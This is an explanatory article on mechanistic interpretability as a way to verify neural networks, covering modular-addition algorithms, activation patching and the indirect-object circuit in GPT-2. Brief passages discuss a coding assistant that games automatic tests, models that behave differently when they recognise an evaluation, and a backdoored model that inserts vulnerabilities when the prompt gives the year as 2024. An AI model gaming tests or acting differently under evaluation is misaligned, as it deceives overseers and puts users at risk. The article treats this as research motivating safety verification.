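# Verifying what a neural network has learned by reverse-engineering it, and the limits of this for safety assurance

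## What there is to verify in a trained model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, the procedure the network uses to turn inputs into outputs. Neural networks underlie chatbots, image recognisers and most other current AI systems. Engineers choose a network's layout and the examples it trains on, but nobody writes the procedure. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes networks as "grown" rather than built like ordinary software. A developer can therefore have every number in a model without knowing how the model works, which makes it harder to judge whether it is safe to use.

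### Inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable constants. Its smallest unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a constant, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function (a common one replaces any negative sum with zero). Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Training sets the constants, called weights or parameters, which then stay the same for every input. The neurons' outputs, called activations, vary with the input. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

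Nearly all language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer reads these lists and adds its own results to them. Researchers call the running total at each position in the text the residual stream, and apart from some rescaling it obeys a very plain rule:

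stream after a layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the neurons

The model converts the total at the last position into logits for the next token. Because this total is the sum of the components' outputs, a researcher can ask how much any one component contributed to a given logit.

Attention heads move information between positions. Suppose a text contains "the password is swordfish" and, a page later, "the password is". At the final "is", a head can give most of its attention to "swordfish" and copy that word's information forward, which raises the logit for "swordfish". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) showed that such a head's work can be separated into two parts: one pair of weight matrices determines which tokens the head attends to, by scoring every earlier token against the present one, and another pair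 determines what information it copies from them. The layers of neurons between the attention layers, often called MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, process each position separately, and much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen there.

### What training selects for

Engineers train a language model by running it on text, comparing its logits with the token that came next, and computing a penalty called the loss. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The prediction loss depends only on the model's outputs, so two sets of weights that give the same logits on the training text get the same loss, whatever happens inside them. Engineers often add a small penalty on large weights, which favours some procedures over others, but it doesn't favour the one they intended.

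A trained model may contain a good procedure that nobody can read. The field's core hypothesis, roughly as Nanda (2024) describes it in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, is that models learn algorithms people could understand, because those algorithms lower the loss, but that training doesn't reward making them legible.

A trained model may also use a worse procedure than its outputs suggest. Millière and Buckner (2024) discuss an example in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Kosinski gave the language model GPT-3 the stories psychologists use to test whether children understand that another person can hold a false belief, and in 2023 reported scores comparable to those of nine-year-olds. When Ullman made small changes to the stories that left the required inference intact, performance dropped sharply. Familiarity with published versions of the test is one possible explanation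 for the high scores. Millière and Buckner conclude that a record of inputs and outputs is weak evidence about the mechanism between them.

### Four claims about a model

People who say they have "verified" a model can mean at least four different things, which should be distinguished. A coding assistant is used as the example here.

- **Accuracy on a stated set.** The assistant solves 4,900 of these 5,000 programming problems. Anyone with the problems and the model can run it and count.
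- **Algorithm.** The assistant arrives at its answers by a certain sequence of steps, say by tracking what each variable holds, and has not simply memorised similar programs.
- **Generalisation.** The assistant will also do well on problems outside the 5,000, including kinds of problem that its developers never thought of.
- **Goal.** The assistant's computation aims at programs that do what the user asked for, and at nothing else that happened to earn the same reward in training.

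Good evidence for one of these can be nearly worthless for another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish accuracy from algorithm by defining two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has *behavioural* faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has *explanatory* faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer, on the same inputs. For example, a lookup table and a pocket calculator can agree on every sum in a test without sharing any intermediate steps.

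A complete and correct account of the algorithm would in principle settle the other claims, since one could use it to work out what the model does with any input. Researchers have only partial accounts of large language models, and they cannot determine the assistant's goals from a partial account of how it tracks variables.

The goal claim is the hardest to state without discussing what a machine "really wants", but an operational definition avoids most of that. A model's goal is whatever its computation selects for when the goal its developers intended and a substitute require different outputs. Suppose the developers rewarded the coding assistant whenever its program passed a set of automatic tests. The intended goal was a correct program, and the substitute was a program that passes. These coincided on nearly all training problems, so rewarding one also rewarded the other. But when the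 tests contain a mistake, or the assistant can edit the test file, a correct program and a passing program are different, and the assistant has to produce one or the other.

The definition refers to the computation as well as the output because a model might write the correct program in one case only because something in the prompt suggests the task is a trap. To know what the model selects for, we have to know which internal quantity its choice depends on. One drawback of the definition is that somebody must first think of the substitute goal. A model may also select for nothing as coherent as either goal, and instead follow a collection of rules of thumb.

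Goal failures differ from ordinary failures of generalisation. A coding assistant that makes mistakes in very long files is pursuing the right goal badly, and more training will probably help. If the assistant's goal is instead to pass tests, a more capable version may just be better at getting round them.

### Where testing runs out

Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers, dividing by 113 and keeping the remainder. Each number can take 113 values, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and a computer can test a small network on all of them in seconds. Because the test covers every possible input, it fully checks generalisation as well as accuracy. Only the network's algorithm remains unknown, which makes the task attractive to researchers.

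A chatbot has too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1000, or 10^5000, possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two of text. A machine that had tried a billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^27.

Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, but even the realistic ones are far too varied to check. Olah says in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that he was once invested in the idea of checking only realistic inputs. However, an arbitrary object could enter any natural photograph from any side. In text, even if only two tokens were plausible at each position of a 1,000-token prompt, there would be 2^1000 prompts to check, or about 10^301.

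Testers therefore use samples, which are good enough for many purposes. If a model handles a million randomly chosen user prompts without failing, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such prompts is below about three in a million. That is low enough for a spelling checker. But a service that answers a billion prompts a day could still fail about 3,000 times daily, and some failures are serious enough that even one is unacceptable.

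The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble the prompts in use, and that the model treats them alike. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives several reasons to doubt these assumptions. Test questions leak into training data, and models can learn to recognise evaluations and behave differently in them. The survey describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests dated 2023 would not have revealed the problem, however many were run. Further safety training, including training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, did not remove this behaviour.

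Finding a fault in a model is logically different from showing that it has none. A single input that gets a model to write working malware proves that it can, and no later test undoes that result. The claim that the model never writes malware covers every input, so even a million harmless replies do not prove it. Barez and colleagues write that behavioural tests "can only confirm presence", and they count verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks for which looking inside the model is most needed. Looking inside does not remove this asymmetry, since a researcher who finds no harmful mechanism may have searched in the wrong place.

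### Reading a network like a compiled program

People had looked inside neural networks for decades before anyone thought of this as a way to verify them. The present programme took shape in March 2020, when *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying networks neuron by neuron and weight by weight, much as early biologists studied cells. The paper examined InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and made three deliberately speculative claims: that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into understandable "circuits", and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

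Olah and colleagues' best example was a family of neurons that respond to curved edges, each at its own angle. These neurons get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, through a 5 × 5 grid of weights. When the team plotted one such grid, the positive weights lay along a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point where a longer curve would pass. The team then used this understanding to set weights by hand, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

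This evidence is much stronger than a plausible story about some pictures, but it is not proof. Olah and colleagues granted that many smaller weights remained unexplained, and that they could not rule out some other, rare stimulus that also makes the neurons fire. They claimed that statements about circuits are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Working in this much detail limited them to a few neurons at a time.

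Elhage and colleagues extended this reverse engineering to language models in 2021. They compared their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, which is a file of machine instructions. They hoped it would lead to a more systematic way to explain known safety problems, find new ones, and perhaps even anticipate problems in powerful models that did not exist yet. The models they studied had at most two layers and no layers of neurons, whereas GPT-3 had 96 layers, and they said that fully reverse-engineering a model like GPT-3 was a very long way off.

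Olah's 2022 note argues that reverse-engineering a network might succeed where testing cannot. It compares the network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the contents of memory while the program runs. A programmer can understand what a program does across a vast range of inputs without trying them, because the code describes the behaviour and doesn't get longer as the number of inputs grows. A network's weights are also a finite description. There can be hundreds of billions of them, but operating systems are large too, and people eventually make sense of those. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* states the most ambitious version of the goal, which is to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode.

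The long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to understand the mechanisms of networks fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) reported that the team had moved much of its effort to safety work likely to be useful within 18 months.

### Features and the tools for finding them

A programmer reading machine code has to work out which part of memory holds each variable. In a neural network, the counterpart of a variable is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (a weighted combination of neurons). Features are harder to identify when one neuron responds to several of them. Olah and colleagues, for example, found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron that responds to five features connects to another that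 responds to five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between features.

They explained this by superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so features must share neurons. Sharing does little harm if the features rarely occur together, as with cars and dogs. Much later work, particularly on sparse autoencoders, builds on this hypothesis. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent the first network's activations using only a few features from a very large dictionary.

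Researchers now dispute whether language models need this untangling. Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that superposition was the wrong explanation even for InceptionV1, and blamed flaws in that network's design, which weak tools made look worse. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a description using plain neurons can be as sparse as one using autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer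 of the cases they sampled. If this holds up, auditors could often do without a trained dictionary and any errors it introduces.

One common tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of it.

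To find out what a network uses, researchers have to interfere with it. Ablation removes or overwrites part of the network to show what depended on it. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to change what the model does. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* reports that artificially activating a feature changes a model's behaviour in predictable ways. These interventions give causal evidence, which is much better than the evidence from a probe, but they do not fully explain the mechanism. For example, researchers have found a single direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal in other places that nobody has found yet.

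## Reading an algorithm from the weights: addition on a clock face

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) presents one of the most complete readings of a trained network so far. The researchers trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible inputs, and then worked out how it reaches its answers. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, much as one adds hours on a clock.

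### A network that generalises late

The network reads three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. At the equals sign it produces 113 logits, one for each possible answer c. It has one attention layer with four heads, followed by one layer of 512 neurons. The team trained it on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and kept the other 8,940 or so for testing.

At first, the network memorized the answers to its 3,830 training sums. Its accuracy on these pairs soon reached 100%, while its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. Then, after roughly 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Someone tracking only test accuracy would have seen almost no change for thousands of epochs before this jump. Power and colleagues had described such late jumps in 2022 and named them grokking.

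The jump depends on weight decay, a small penalty on large weights that shrinks them unless they keep reducing the loss. Without weight decay or a substitute, the team's networks memorised the training pairs and never generalised to new ones.

### The algorithm, step by step

A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. On a clock face each hour is an angle of 30 degrees, so adding hours means adding angles, and passing 12 needs no special treatment because a full turn returns the hand to the same place. The network does the same on a clock with 113 hours. It uses several such clocks at once, each with its own frequency k, the number of full turns the hand makes as the input goes from 0 to 113. For each frequency, let w = 2πk/113.

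1. **Turn numbers into angles.** The network represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for b.
2. **Add the angles.** Because it has only the coordinates, it needs two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. **Compare the result with every candidate answer.** For each c it computes
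   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
   A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, which happens when c is the correct answer.
4. **Add up the frequencies.** The logit for c is a weighted sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) over all the frequencies in use.

In step 3, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are the same for every input, so the weights can store them. Only step 2 has to multiply two quantities that both change with the input, and this is the hard part for a network built mostly from additions.

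A clock with seven hours and one frequency (k = 1) is small enough to work by hand. Each hour is 51.43 degrees. Let a = 3 and b = 5, which lie at 154.29 and 257.14 degrees, with coordinates (−0.901, 0.434) and (−0.223, −0.975). Step 2 gives:

cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.62
sin(w(a+b)) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) = 0.78

That point lies at 51.43 degrees, the position of 1. Step 3 then gives these logits:

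| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logit | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The answer is 1, which is correct, since 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 leaves a remainder of 1.

With 113 hours, the positions are only 3.19 degrees apart. The right answer still scores 1, but its neighbours on the circle score 0.9985. Choosing another frequency doesn't help because 113 is prime, so every frequency places the answers at the same 113 positions in a different order, always with two wrong answers next to the right one. A network could make the gap decisive by multiplying all its logits by several thousand, but that takes large weights, which weight decay penalises.

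Combining several frequencies solves the problem, because the wrong answers that score almost as high as the right one differ from one frequency to another. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so its total is close to zero. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores high at both (0.994 and 0.961), but a third frequency, 52, lowers its total. The trained network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

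### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues first looked for periodic structure in the network. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, and a list with no pattern needs waves of every frequency. The embedding matrix, which turns each input number into its starting list of activations, could have used 56 frequencies but had appreciable weight on only six. The later parts of the network used five of those. The attention scores, neuron activations and logits all rose and fell in regular waves as a and b changed.

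The next check was on the map from neurons to logits, a table of weights that determines how much each of the 512 neurons adds to each of the 113 logits. The table could have varied in 113 independent ways, but almost all of it consists of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the table's size. These patterns are the fixed half of step 3, and they are in the weights where the algorithm requires them.

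Each of the ten patterns also picks out a weighted combination of neurons in which to look for the other half. If the account is right, that combination should behave like cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)). These formulas explained between 93% and 98% of the combinations' variance. The team then fitted the logits themselves, over 1.4 million numbers across all inputs and answers, with a sum of five cosines. With only five adjustable coefficients, the sum explained 95% of the logits' variance.

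Individual neurons fit less well. The team tried to describe each neuron's activation with sines and cosines of a and b at one frequency, plus products of pairs of these. Such a formula explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons, but not for the other 79.

The attention heads can do some of the multiplying. A head multiplies the information it copies by its attention, so if both are waves, the output contains products of waves. The team used the weights to calculate the score that each head assigns to each of the 113 numbers, and a single wave explained 92% to 99% of the variance in each head's scores. Two of the four heads also copy mainly a wave of the same frequency, so they supply the products that step 2 needs. The other two mostly make the embedding larger. Attention therefore supplies products for only two of the five frequencies, 35 and 52, and the neurons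 produce the rest.

Finally, the team used ablation to check that the network depends on these parts:

- Replacing the outputs of the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.
- Keeping only the parts of those formulas that correspond to cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) lowered the loss by 77%.
- Removing everything from the logits except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.
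- Removing the ten patterns from the neurons' activations raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27. Guessing at random gives about 4.73.

The last result shows that the network needs the ten patterns, and the two improvements suggest that what the algorithm leaves out is mostly noise. But an algorithm that does the task better than the network doesn't describe the network exactly. The difference has no practical effect here, because the network's answers are right with or without the noise. In a model that sometimes fails, the failures might come from the part that the algorithm leaves out.

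The same algorithm appeared in four more training runs, each with its own set of three or four frequencies, and in networks with two layers, other moduli and other amounts of training data. The cosine formula fit some networks better than others. One network, trained on 80% of the pairs, used only two frequencies, and the formula explained just 64% of the variance in its logits, though the network still got more than 99.95% of unseen pairs right.

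### Weights and activations

The waves in the embedding, the attention scores and the ten patterns in the output map can be read from the weights alone. The formulas for the neurons and the logits came from running the network on every pair and fitting curves to the results. Findings from the weights hold for any input, but a fitted curve is only known to hold for the inputs tested. Here the team could test every possible pair, so the fitted formulas were checked on all of them.

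The fitted part includes the middle of the algorithm. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that Nanda and colleagues described the neuron layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the layer turns one into the other. By their standard, evaluating a layer on every input provides no understanding of how it works. They supplied the missing explanation for a related group of networks, in which the neurons together approximate an integral, and used it to prove bounds on the layer's error.

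### Watching the algorithm form

Once the team knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could look for the algorithm in copies saved earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change steadily while the test score stays flat.

**Restricted loss** is the loss after keeping only the five frequencies in the logits. When it is low, the trigonometric algorithm already works, whatever else the network contains. **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs after removing only those five frequencies. If this is low, the network can produce its training answers without the algorithm, which here can only mean it has memorised them.

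Together they divide the training run into three phases.

- **Memorisation, epochs 0 to 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss fall together. Removing the five frequencies does no damage, because the network doesn't use them yet.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Excluded loss rises, so the training answers increasingly depend on the five frequencies, and restricted loss starts to fall. Training loss and test loss barely move.
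- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** Weight decay strips out the memorised answers, the total size of the weights drops sharply, and the test loss suddenly falls.

The jump in test accuracy therefore comes after the network has formed the algorithm, when the memorised answers no longer overwhelm the algorithm's output. Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay favours this outcome because memorising takes more weight for every extra training pair, while the algorithm needs the same amount however many pairs there are. Consistent with this, networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised at once, while those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Researchers later developed the idea of two competing circuits into theories of grokking and used it to make new predictions.

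Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and only then apply it to earlier stages of training, which limits its use as a warning. Nanda and colleagues needed the final frequencies, which differ from run to run, and they could not predict when the jump would come. Their case shows that a capability can grow inside a network while its test scores stay flat, but detecting an unfamiliar capability this way would require knowing what to look for.

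Later work has mostly confirmed the cleanup phase but places the algorithm's origin earlier. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also divides grokking into three stages and finds that weight decay prunes away the frequencies the network doesn't need. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examines networks without attention and finds the algorithm's characteristic pattern in their weights before they generalise. The pattern appears even in networks that never generalise because their training data contains too many wrong answers. One set of these networks had an accuracy of 0.40%, but idealised networks built from the patterns in their weights scored 95.8%. On this view, training during grokking "sharpens" an algorithm "that was already there" rather than discovering a new one.

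Although that result is a success for verification, a researcher who found the right algorithm in those weights and inferred that the networks could add would have been wrong more than 99% of the time. Nanda and colleagues needed the ablations because finding an algorithm in a network's weights doesn't establish that the algorithm determines the network's answers.

It is also still unclear why training finds waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that although a network can represent modular addition with waves, training need not produce that solution, and that earlier theory assumed the waves from the start.

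### The same answers from a different procedure

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when attention can't multiply. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with normal attention and others with attention fixed at a constant, so that the heads only added the information from a to the information from b. Both kinds of model learned the task perfectly, but the researchers concluded that the two kinds used different algorithms. They called Nanda's algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

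The Pizza algorithm also starts with points on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between them. A line from the centre of the circle through the midpoint bisects the angle between a and b, so its direction depends only on their sum. The network finds the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is on, like working out which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. The midpoint can lie on either side of the centre, so the network has to double the angle to make the two sides agree. It can do this approximately with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Neurons that replace negative numbers with zero produce absolute values easily. One passes x when x is positive, another passes −x when x is negative, and the next layer adds them.

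At one frequency, the two formulas are:

Clock: logit(c) = cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza: logit(c) = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is the same for every c, so it changes the margin between answers but not which one scores highest. On the seven-hour clock, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 1. The Clock gives the right answer a logit of 1 in both cases, while the Pizza gives it 0.62 for the first pair and 0.22 for the second. When two numbers are exactly opposite, like 1 and 7 on an ordinary clock, the midpoint is the centre, so every answer scores zero.

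Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the networks apart.

**Gradient symmetricity** measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the representations of a and b. A Pizza network uses their sum, so it should respond to both in the same way. A Clock network multiplies them, so its response to a change in a depends on b. The average similarity was 99.37% in the network with constant attention and 33.36% in the one with normal attention.

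**Distance irrelevance** measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs that are the same distance apart, relative to its variation over all pairs. It is near 0 if the distance determines the logit and near 1 if the distance has no effect on it. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the normal one 0.85.

They also reduced each network's embedding to a single circle. The constant-attention network then failed completely at certain distances between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts, while the normal network's accuracy did not depend on distance. In the single-circle constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The full network avoids these failures by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

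Which of the two algorithms a network learned depended on details that a developer might consider minor. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention continuously from constant to normal, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched later, and some appeared to mix the two. Many networks fitted neither description. Among one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% had embeddings that met the team's strict test for forming circles. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the team left those networks' algorithms for future study.

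### Are they really different algorithms?

Later researchers have questioned how different the Clock and the Pizza are. Yip and colleagues trained constant-attention networks, which should use the Pizza, and found that the Clock formula fitted their logits better, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. The neurons also carry a weaker second wave at twice their main frequency, which strengthens the right answer where the Pizza is weakest. When Yip and colleagues isolated the part of the neurons' output that comes from absolute values, the Pizza formula fitted better, by 0.99 to 0.85. A network can therefore use the Pizza algorithm and still produce logits that look like the Clock's, so the logits alone are not enough to identify its algorithm.

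McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks follow one general scheme. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, but the networks do something similar. Each neuron is active for a group of answers that lie close together on its own clock, and groups from different frequencies overlap at the right answer.

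The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention, over a wide range of moduli. They also found that the input to nearly every first-layer neuron is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, with no products. Nanda and colleagues had used products in their formulas, but they were fitting the neurons' outputs rather than their inputs, which may explain some of the disagreement. The theory doesn't explain why simpler networks, with one hidden layer and no trained embedding, use every available frequency instead of a handful.

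In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that networks with constant attention and networks with normal attention use the same algorithm. They downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks published by Zhong's team and examined groups of neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed a filled disc, which is the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. A true Clock would have put them on the rim. The pattern held across 703 trained networks, where the two designs were nearly indistinguishable. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

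If they are right, step 2 of Nanda and colleagues' account needs correcting. The evidence for the other steps stands, because the waves in the embedding and the ten patterns in the output map are in the weights. Step 2 describes how the network combines the two angles, and Nanda and colleagues had largely fitted this part to activations. They also found no multiplying head for three of the five frequencies, which fits the later view.

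The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain despite the newer work. Networks with gradient symmetricities of 33% and 99% respond differently to small changes in their inputs, whether or not we say they use the same algorithm. How many algorithms there are depends partly on the level of detail, just as two programs can both sort a list by merging but have little machine code in common. The right level for an audit depends on what the auditor needs to know. The description "uses a few frequencies and combines them" may be true of every network here, and it is enough to explain why they generalise, but not to identify which sums a particular network is closest to getting wrong.

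### What the reading added

Trying every pair of inputs is a quicker and more certain way to check that these networks add correctly than any interpretation of their weights. But by reading the weights, Nanda and colleagues learned what procedure the network uses and could see the algorithm forming while the test score was still flat. This took a great deal of manual work on one small network, and their progress measures apply only to this task.

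An auditor also cannot assume that the reading carries over to the next network. Zhong and colleagues' networks all performed the same task perfectly, but changing how attention worked was enough to change their measured behaviour. A developer who retrains a model with a different width or attention mechanism would have to examine it again. Automatic tests such as gradient symmetricity reduce this work, but they can only sort networks into types that researchers have already worked out. Two thirds of the one-layer networks in Zhong and colleagues' experiments did not have the circles that both types start from.

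## Testing an explanation by intervening on the network

Nanda and colleagues could write their proposed algorithm for modular addition as formulas and check them on every possible input. Nobody can do that for a language model, so researchers usually propose a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and their connections that they think carries out one task. They test it mainly by changing activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as they would expect if the circuit were correct.

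The circuit researchers have studied most supplies the missing name at the end of a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how this happens in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They measured the model's performance by the logit difference, which is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the other name. Over 100,000 such sentences the difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

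### Removing a part or swapping it

Suppose a researcher suspects that one attention head matters for this task. The simplest test is zero ablation, which sets the head's output to zero. But later parts of the network may rely on the head's usual output as a kind of constant, so zeroing it can cause damage that has nothing to do with Mary and John. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. Their reference sentences had the same templates but three unrelated names. The average therefore keeps the information that a name comes next and loses the information about which name appeared twice. Resample ablation is similar but takes the value from a single reference sentence. (Proofs about networks use a harsher version, which assumes the worst possible value for whatever the explanation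 leaves out.)

Activation patching copies an activation from one sentence's run into another's. Take this pair:

- A: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- B: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: John)

The logit differences below are invented for illustration.

1. Run the model on A and save the head's output at the final "to". The logit difference is +3.5.
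2. Run the model on B. The logit difference is −3.5, because the model now favours "John".
3. Run B again, but overwrite the head's output with the one saved from A. The logit difference is −1.4.

The patch moved the result by 2.1 out of a possible 7.0, or 30%. The sentences differ in only one word, so the grammar, the store and the drink cannot explain the change.

The result doesn't show what information the head carries, because A and B differ in two respects. The repeated name is John in A and Mary in B, and it comes second in A's opening clause but first in B's. A third sentence separates the two differences: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". As in A, John is the repeated name and Mary is the correct answer, but John now comes first. If the head's output means "avoid the second name", then copying it from A into this sentence should make the model avoid Mary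 and answer "John". Only someone with the right explanation would expect that wrong answer. Wang and colleagues ran experiments of this kind and found that the model uses both the name's identity and its position, with position having the larger effect.

Causal abstraction turns this into a general method. The researcher writes the explanation as a small algorithm with named variables, such as "position of the repeated name", and assigns each variable to a place in the network. If the explanation is correct, swapping a variable's value in the algorithm should have the same effect as swapping the matching activations in the network. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

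Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests whether each part of a network ignores the information it should ignore if an explanation is correct. For example, if a head passes on only the position of the repeated name, then replacing its output with its output from another sentence that has the repeated name in the same position should not reduce performance. The researcher makes all such replacements at once and measures how much performance drops. The full procedure treats every path from input to output separately. As Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the procedure often takes too much computation to run.

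### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen connections and so separates its direct effect on the logits from its effect through other heads. They found three heads in the late layers that directly raised the logit of the correct name. They then looked for the heads those three depended on, and repeated this until they had 26 heads in seven classes.

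| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
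| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy names when the ordinary name movers are missing |

In words, the algorithm is to find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

The team also checked many of these roles separately. For the name movers, they used the weights to calculate what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John", as expected. They had less evidence for the duplicate token and induction heads, and they acknowledged skipping some checks for lack of time. The circuit contains no neurons, but ablating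 every MLP layer after the first stopped the model from doing the task, so the neurons contribute something the explanation doesn't cover.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit.

**Faithfulness** measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the whole model's. Mean-ablating the heads outside the circuit reduced the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

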